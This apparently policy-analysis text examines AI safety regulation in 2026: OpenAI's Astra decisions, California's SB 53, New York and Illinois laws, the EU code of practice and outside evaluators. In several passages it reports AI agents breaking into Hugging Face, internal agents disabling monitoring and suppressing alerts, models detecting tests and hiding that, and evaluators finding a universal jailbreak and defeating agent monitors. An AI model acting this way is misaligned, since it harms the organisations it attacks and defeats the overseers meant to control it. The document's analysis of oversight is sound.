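Companies sometimes report results that cost them money. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on an unreleased model, later named GPT-6 Astra, until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company also kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

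OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

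These decisions are evidence that a company can judge its own product unfavourably. A pause delays revenue and may let a competitor catch up. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the stronger example, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. OpenAI gave up less by classifying Astra as Critical, because its framework required stronger safeguards for such a model but did not forbid its release. OpenAI began a limited release within days. The label also indicated to customers that the model was exceptionally capable.

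OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. In July, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A company has less to gain from hiding a danger when outsiders are already investigating a related one. In February, when OpenAI was getting less attention, critics had accused it of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

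Occasional admissions also don't show how many dangers a company misses or leaves unreported. Gujarat's auditors reported some violations too, and only the re-checks revealed how many they had left out. Outsiders rarely repeat AI evaluations with the same access to the model, so nobody can make that comparison for them. The Astra decisions show that OpenAI's tests can produce an unwelcome result and that its executives will sometimes act on it, but not how often this happens.

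OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes more of the company's precautions, with separate protections for research, internal use and public release, beginning with isolated test environments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Critical was the higher of that framework's two thresholds, so OpenAI will also write any further threshold for models more dangerous than Astra.

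## State laws in the US that bind AI developers to their own frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These developers still choose most of what their frameworks contain. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

### Which companies and which dangers

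The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 calculations. Companies that train such models are frontier developers, but only large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it earned that much. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause that sets the fines names only large developers.

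The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

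### What the developer decides for itself

A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before release, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects a model from theft. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no threshold and requires no particular test or safeguard. Read literally, the item on outside evaluators would allow a company to say that it seldom uses them.

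By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The same requirement applies to a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think update would therefore depend largely on criteria that Google had written.

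Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally. They send summaries of these assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without approval. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore relax a rule and follow the relaxed version for up to a month before telling the public. It may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, if it explains the omissions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

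### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that, outside tests designed to provoke this behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

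OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The law's main reporting duty would therefore probably have applied only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they had.

### False statements and whistleblowers

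SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

Employees are most likely to know that a statement is false. The law protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on its investigation. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for any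 officers or directors accused in a report.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. With this kind of protection, the authorised representatives at Boeing who knew about the ten-second simulator result might have been more willing to tell the FAA. But SB 53 gives employees a right to speak, not a duty, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the law to require the head of a compliance unit to inform the regulator.

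An engineer whose job does not involve safety incidents has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. This leaves a gap, because a company with a weak framework can do something dangerous without violating anything.

### How much a $1 million fine deters

Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. In the deterrence condition, a company gains by breaking a rule when *g* > *p* × *F*. If the fine were the only penalty, *F* would be at most $1 million, so a violation that gained the company more than that would be profitable even if detection were certain. The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in $1 million in revenue in about 17.5 hours, and a company with annual revenue of $20 billion does so in 26 minutes.

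Suppose a set of safety tests would delay a release by a week and cost the company $10 million. If the company has a 20% chance of being caught skipping them, the expected fine is at most $200,000 per violation. The attorney general would have to establish 50 violations for the expected fines to equal the $10 million saved. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether ten skipped tests were one violation or ten.

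A company caught breaking a published promise may also lose customers, face other lawsuits and attract stricter regulation. These consequences probably make up more of *F* than the fine does.

The law does less to raise *p*. It does not let the state inspect a developer or repeat its tests, and it requires no audit, so the state has to rely on employees, victims and outsiders who compare a company's published documents. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", who could make better use of this information.

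The incentives are better for incident reporting. Incident reports stay out of the public record, and having an incident is not in itself a violation. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a company may lose little by reporting an incident, but it risks a fine by hiding one. It has more to lose if it expects the report to lead to a larger case, and officials may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government. SB 53 also offers no reduced penalty to a company that admits breaking its framework.

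A developer can usually avoid the calculation by rewriting a rule it finds inconvenient. The burden of doing so, *c* in the earlier model, is publishing a justification and facing any criticism that follows.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

California chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible. Newsom's veto led to a working group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". The final text of SB 53 dropped a provision letting the attorney general make rules. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions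 of the models and companies covered, but only the legislature can adopt them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning in more detail. AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It lets companies design their own controls, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for public bodies to check their claims.

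Letting developers write their own frameworks is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and the same appeal to company expertise supported the FAA's delegation to Boeing. But California's law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Officials can use reports and published summaries to notice contradictions in what a company discloses, but not to measure what its model can do. Ziosi et al. accept that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also regard several important choices as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

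Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in those choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will read the developers' reports. Carnegie discloses all three moves. They do not make the analysis wrong, but they show how much regulators and companies draw on the same small group of specialists.

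### Enforcing promises without setting a minimum

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer could choose a threshold that no foreseeable model would reach, publish it and comply fully. In bank regulation, by contrast, the output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models.

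Both SB 53 and the Paris Agreement let parties set their own commitments, but only SB 53 punishes them for breaking those commitments. The penalty makes a developer's promises more credible, but without a minimum for what a framework must promise, it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If two companies skip the same test for dangerous behaviour, the one that promised to run it may owe $1 million, while the one that made no such promise would owe no penalty.

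Public comparison works against this incentive. Customers, employees and researchers can see which companies have weak frameworks, and legislators can later turn the better practices into requirements. Anthropic endorsed the bill and argued that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Formalising them may help with companies that disclose less or are tempted to abandon a commitment, but the law requires little new of the companies that already publish the most.

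### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known dispute under the law came in February 2026, about a month after it took effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own Preparedness Framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

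OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report accompanying the model, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. On this reading, a model could be very good at hacking and not need the safeguards if it lacked that autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify its intent.

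OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, tested the model, and published the interpretation that cleared it when it released the model. The Midas Project argued that a company unsure about its own rule should clarify it before a release. If OpenAI's clarification changed what the rule required, it was arguably a material modification, and SB 53 requires a company to publish the modified framework with a justification.

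Good faith might not have protected OpenAI if a court had agreed with the Midas Project's reading. The statute expressly provides that defence for misleading statements, but not for failing to follow a framework. An honest misreading might still have led to a smaller fine, because the amount depends on severity. Clearer drafting would reduce such disputes, but a company that writes its own rules has a reason to keep some of them vague.

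The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

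California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which apply to businesses generally. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents.

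These older laws offer stronger remedies than a fine of $1 million. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also does not have to show that a model crossed a threshold that OpenAI chose. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so a court may still apply its own standard of reasonable care to a developer with a modest framework.

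The complaint also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. Bonta cited the company's early October report that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Courts need such evidence, but its use may lead other companies to conclude that candour is risky. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had worked openly to understand and address it. A judge has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

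### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The framework sets out tiers for judging a model's abilities and describes safeguards, protection against theft and the company's response to incidents.

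Anthropic gained more freedom over its voluntary policy by separating it from its compliance framework. The company can be fined for breaking a promise in the compliance framework, and it must publish a justification if it changes that document. Neither rule applies to the voluntary policy if Anthropic is right that the policy lies outside the law's framework requirement. A company in this position has a reason to limit the binding document to commitments it is sure to keep and to put more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy.

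Anthropic says its voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond or differs from what regulations require. A good argument for keeping such a policy voluntary is that a company that could be fined over any sentence in it would be reluctant to experiment with new commitments, and readers would lose a useful statement of the company's views.

In February 2026, Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop its promise to pause. It regarded this policy as voluntary and separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic had argued in December that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. It made the February change openly, and the law did not prevent it.

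The act's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not legally make a false claim to be following its voluntary policy. The attorney general might also argue that the policy itself counts as a framework, because the act defines the term broadly as documented protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks.

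### New York, Illinois and independent audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher fine is about two days' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. The new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services may matter more than the fines, because the department already supervises banks and insurers and is used to questioning what companies report about themselves.

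Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could make detection much more likely than employees and watchdogs can, but the Gujarat trial suggests they would be much less effective if developers chose and paid their own auditors and nobody repeated the tests.

What an audit covers matters as much as who performs it. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework can catch a skipped test but has no basis for objecting to a threshold that is too high. If the published result is only a statement of compliance, readers cannot tell whether the auditor repeated any measurements or just read the company's records.

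In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and would check whether it complied with its own safety plan. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, a much larger deterrent than California's, but developers would still write the rules they are audited against and hire the auditors.

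### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The same draft would, for three years, pre-empt (override) state laws that regulate how companies build AI models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group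 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that the administration cannot override state laws on its own authority.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the central subjects of the three state laws. In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which states could keep rules that protect the public better than the federal ones. Officials or courts would then have to decide which rules are better when, for example, a federal law requires audits but allows 15 days for incident reports, while a state law requires reports within 72 hours but no audits.

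Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, so the bill's prospects now depend on the new majority that takes over in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At a panel on 1 December, a technology industry representative argued for one national standard, saying that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. That argument applies less to SB 53, which spares most small companies, than to state laws on how businesses use AI. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, who has proposed a similar law on safety plans and whistleblowers, objected to a three-year bar on state action, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

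## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Many companies that make general-purpose AI models show that they comply with EU law by following a code of practice they helped shape. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to test general-purpose models, fine their developers and keep models off the European market. California, by contrast, can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework but cannot test its models.

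### What the law requires and what the code adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever it is based. Each of these companies, which the Act calls providers, must document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The article does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk is acceptable.

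The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in some of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, while other providers must show compliance another way. But the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can therefore find a signatory in breach.

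The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### Separate meetings for the model providers

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They produced three drafts and a final text, and more than 1,000 participants from universities, campaign groups and industry commented. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions surveys, working groups and separate workshops for providers. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that leading US companies also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

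Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that large technology companies used this access to weaken the code. Its article *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

The chairs of the safety chapter described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, presented the companies' involvement as a strength. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* quotes her as saying that the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said more bluntly that providers had "obtained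 important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

There is good reason to meet providers separately, since they know how their tests work and may not want to discuss security in front of competitors. Exclusive access to a late draft is harder to defend, because it lets a company ask for a change before anyone else has seen the wording. In the earlier model of a party that moves the threshold instead of breaking the rule, this lowers *c*, the cost of getting the rule changed.

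### What happened to the list of risks

One way to test the complaint is to compare the risks that each draft required every signatory to assess. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, kept four. It no longer listed automated AI research separately, and it moved threats to fundamental rights, including discrimination, to a second list of risks for companies to consider.

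The drafters explained that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot foresee, so the businesses that build applications with it should be responsible for human rights violations. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* reports that human rights groups condemned the change as a "downgrading" of fundamental rights.

The final text keeps the four compulsory risks, but each signatory must also list other risks its model could pose and decide which are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the categories to draw on for this list include public health, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.

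The complaint is therefore partly justified. The compulsory list shrank while companies were lobbying against the drafts, and it never regained its original length. However, this timing does not prove that lobbying caused the change, and the drafters' explanation is reasonable. Benifei also said that members of parliament had secured provisions on fundamental rights in the final draft, so providers were not the only group with influence. The code still gives signatories more discretion over discrimination than over biological weapons. They must include biological weapons in their assessment, but they can look at discrimination, conclude that their model poses no systemic risk of that kind and stop there.

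### Risk tiers that the company defines

Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The framework defines risk tiers, which resemble the capability thresholds in voluntary frameworks, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Anthropic's voluntary threshold for biological weapons might need to be defined more exactly to meet these requirements.

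The signatory also estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far, and explains its assumptions. The estimate could give the AI Office early warning, and the office can later compare it with what happened.

Before it releases a model, the company must go through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks, including the four compulsory ones.
2. It analyses each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence such as records of past incidents.
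3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

The code sets no maximum for the risk a company may accept and only requires the company to justify its choice, whereas the Basel rules fix a confidence level for banks' capital. The code does require a "state-of-the-art" framework, which gives the AI Office grounds to object if a company ignores better methods.

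The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. It must record how and why it changed the document. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and list any breaches. For each model, it sends the office a Model Report on the risks it found and the measures it took. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies publish only summaries of these documents, and only when needed to reduce risks.

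Signatories must report a serious incident within as little as two days if it affects critical infrastructure. Under the code, such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This slightly reduces the risk of reporting, but the code does not guarantee a smaller fine if the report reveals a breach.

### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access evaluators should receive, which can include the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because a filter can hide a dangerous ability without removing it.

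A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that similarity depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

The first exception saves companies from repeating expensive tests after a trivial update. It also lets them make the initial comparison themselves, as Google did when it relied on Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations for its updated Deep Think mode. Deep Think's benchmark score had more than doubled, so it would be hard to call comparable under the code, which sets a stricter test than Google's initial reasoning did. The second exception reflects a shortage of evaluators, but a company may make the shortage worse by offering a low fee or a tight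 deadline. In either case, the company still chooses who tests its model, as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors.

### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026. The Act applies to these companies even if they do not sign the code.

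Signing the code is weak evidence that a company follows good practice. Mistral signed it, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company's safety framework an F in June 2026. The reviewers based the grade on public evidence, and Mistral may have sent the AI Office documents that they did not see.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

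A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it had a 20 percent chance of being caught skipping its safety tests, the expected fine could reach €120 million, compared with at most $200,000 per violation in California. The Commission would have to consider how serious the breach was and might impose far less, but the maximum is large enough to outweigh the cost of a week's delay.

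The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how an evaluation would work. The Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for at least as much access as the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, because the company might otherwise learn the test questions and adjust its model to them.

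The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any provider, or have had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert but, unlike a state under nuclear safeguards, cannot refuse one. In urgent cases, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

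The Commission can also get information from sources other than the providers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where employees and contractors can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. A panel of independent scientists can send alerts that allow the Commission to use its powers, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

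### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

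OpenAI and Anthropic were already under scrutiny because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said in July that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

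On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them, which took place in Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq also received incomplete declarations, but they did not face another problem Virkkunen raised, which is that companies sometimes do not know what their own AI agents are doing.

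The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. Signatories of the code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted that they should also manage risks during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so a company that broke this commitment would not necessarily owe a fine.

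By early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have used its new powers to evaluate a model, restrict one or fine a provider. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three policy groups urged the Commission to go further if the answers justified it. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

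The AI Office's capacity is a fair concern. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. By comparison, the European Central Bank used about 100 people just to review banks' internal models. The Commission also faces political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is being careful or reluctant.

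### Technical standards

European technical standards may eventually replace the code. The Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that specify what parts of the Act require. National standards organisations send experts to the two bodies' joint committee on AI, and many of these experts work for technology companies or consultancies. Companies can afford to pay staff for years of committee work, but few campaign groups can.

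Following an approved standard has a stronger legal effect than following the code, because authorities must presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the duties it covers. The committee has so far worked mainly on standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Virkkunen insisted in September 2025 that these standards be ready on time, but they ran late, and the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models, providers will have another chance to shape the duties that the code now describes.

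## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

AI companies let outsiders test their models well before the EU code asked them to. The testers usually saw a nearly finished model shortly before its release, and learned little about how the company had trained it or used it internally. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The two companies' terms differ a good deal, and OpenAI's critics doubt that its evaluators have that kind of access.

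### Short tests of finished models

METR, a nonprofit, grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center that evaluated GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. The team said it could not judge GPT-4 reliably without testing the version OpenAI released and fine-tuning the model (training it further) itself. METR later denied having audited either model. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described such work as informal pilots and said it had no formal agreement committing any company to give it access.

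By 2025 OpenAI was using several outside groups to evaluate a single release. Its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) list the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. METR measured how well the model worked on its own, and Apollo Research tested whether it would deceive people to pursue its own aims. OpenAI said it had paid some private consultants, but that payment had not depended on their findings. This removes the most direct financial incentive to be lenient, though consultants may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

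Testers with little time can also underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that a claim about those abilities is only as strong as the effort made to draw them out, and that the software in which testers run the model can materially change the result.

Timing caused a different problem with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of how well the released safeguards worked.

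Models have also begun to detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning included speculation about this. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Evaluators can search the reasoning for such speculation if the company lets them read it, but Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding signs that they have detected a test. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would gain from deeper access, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

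Evaluators with access inside a company can examine things that no test of a finished model covers. METR's *Updates* describe two such exercises in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

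### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

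OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the investigators said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

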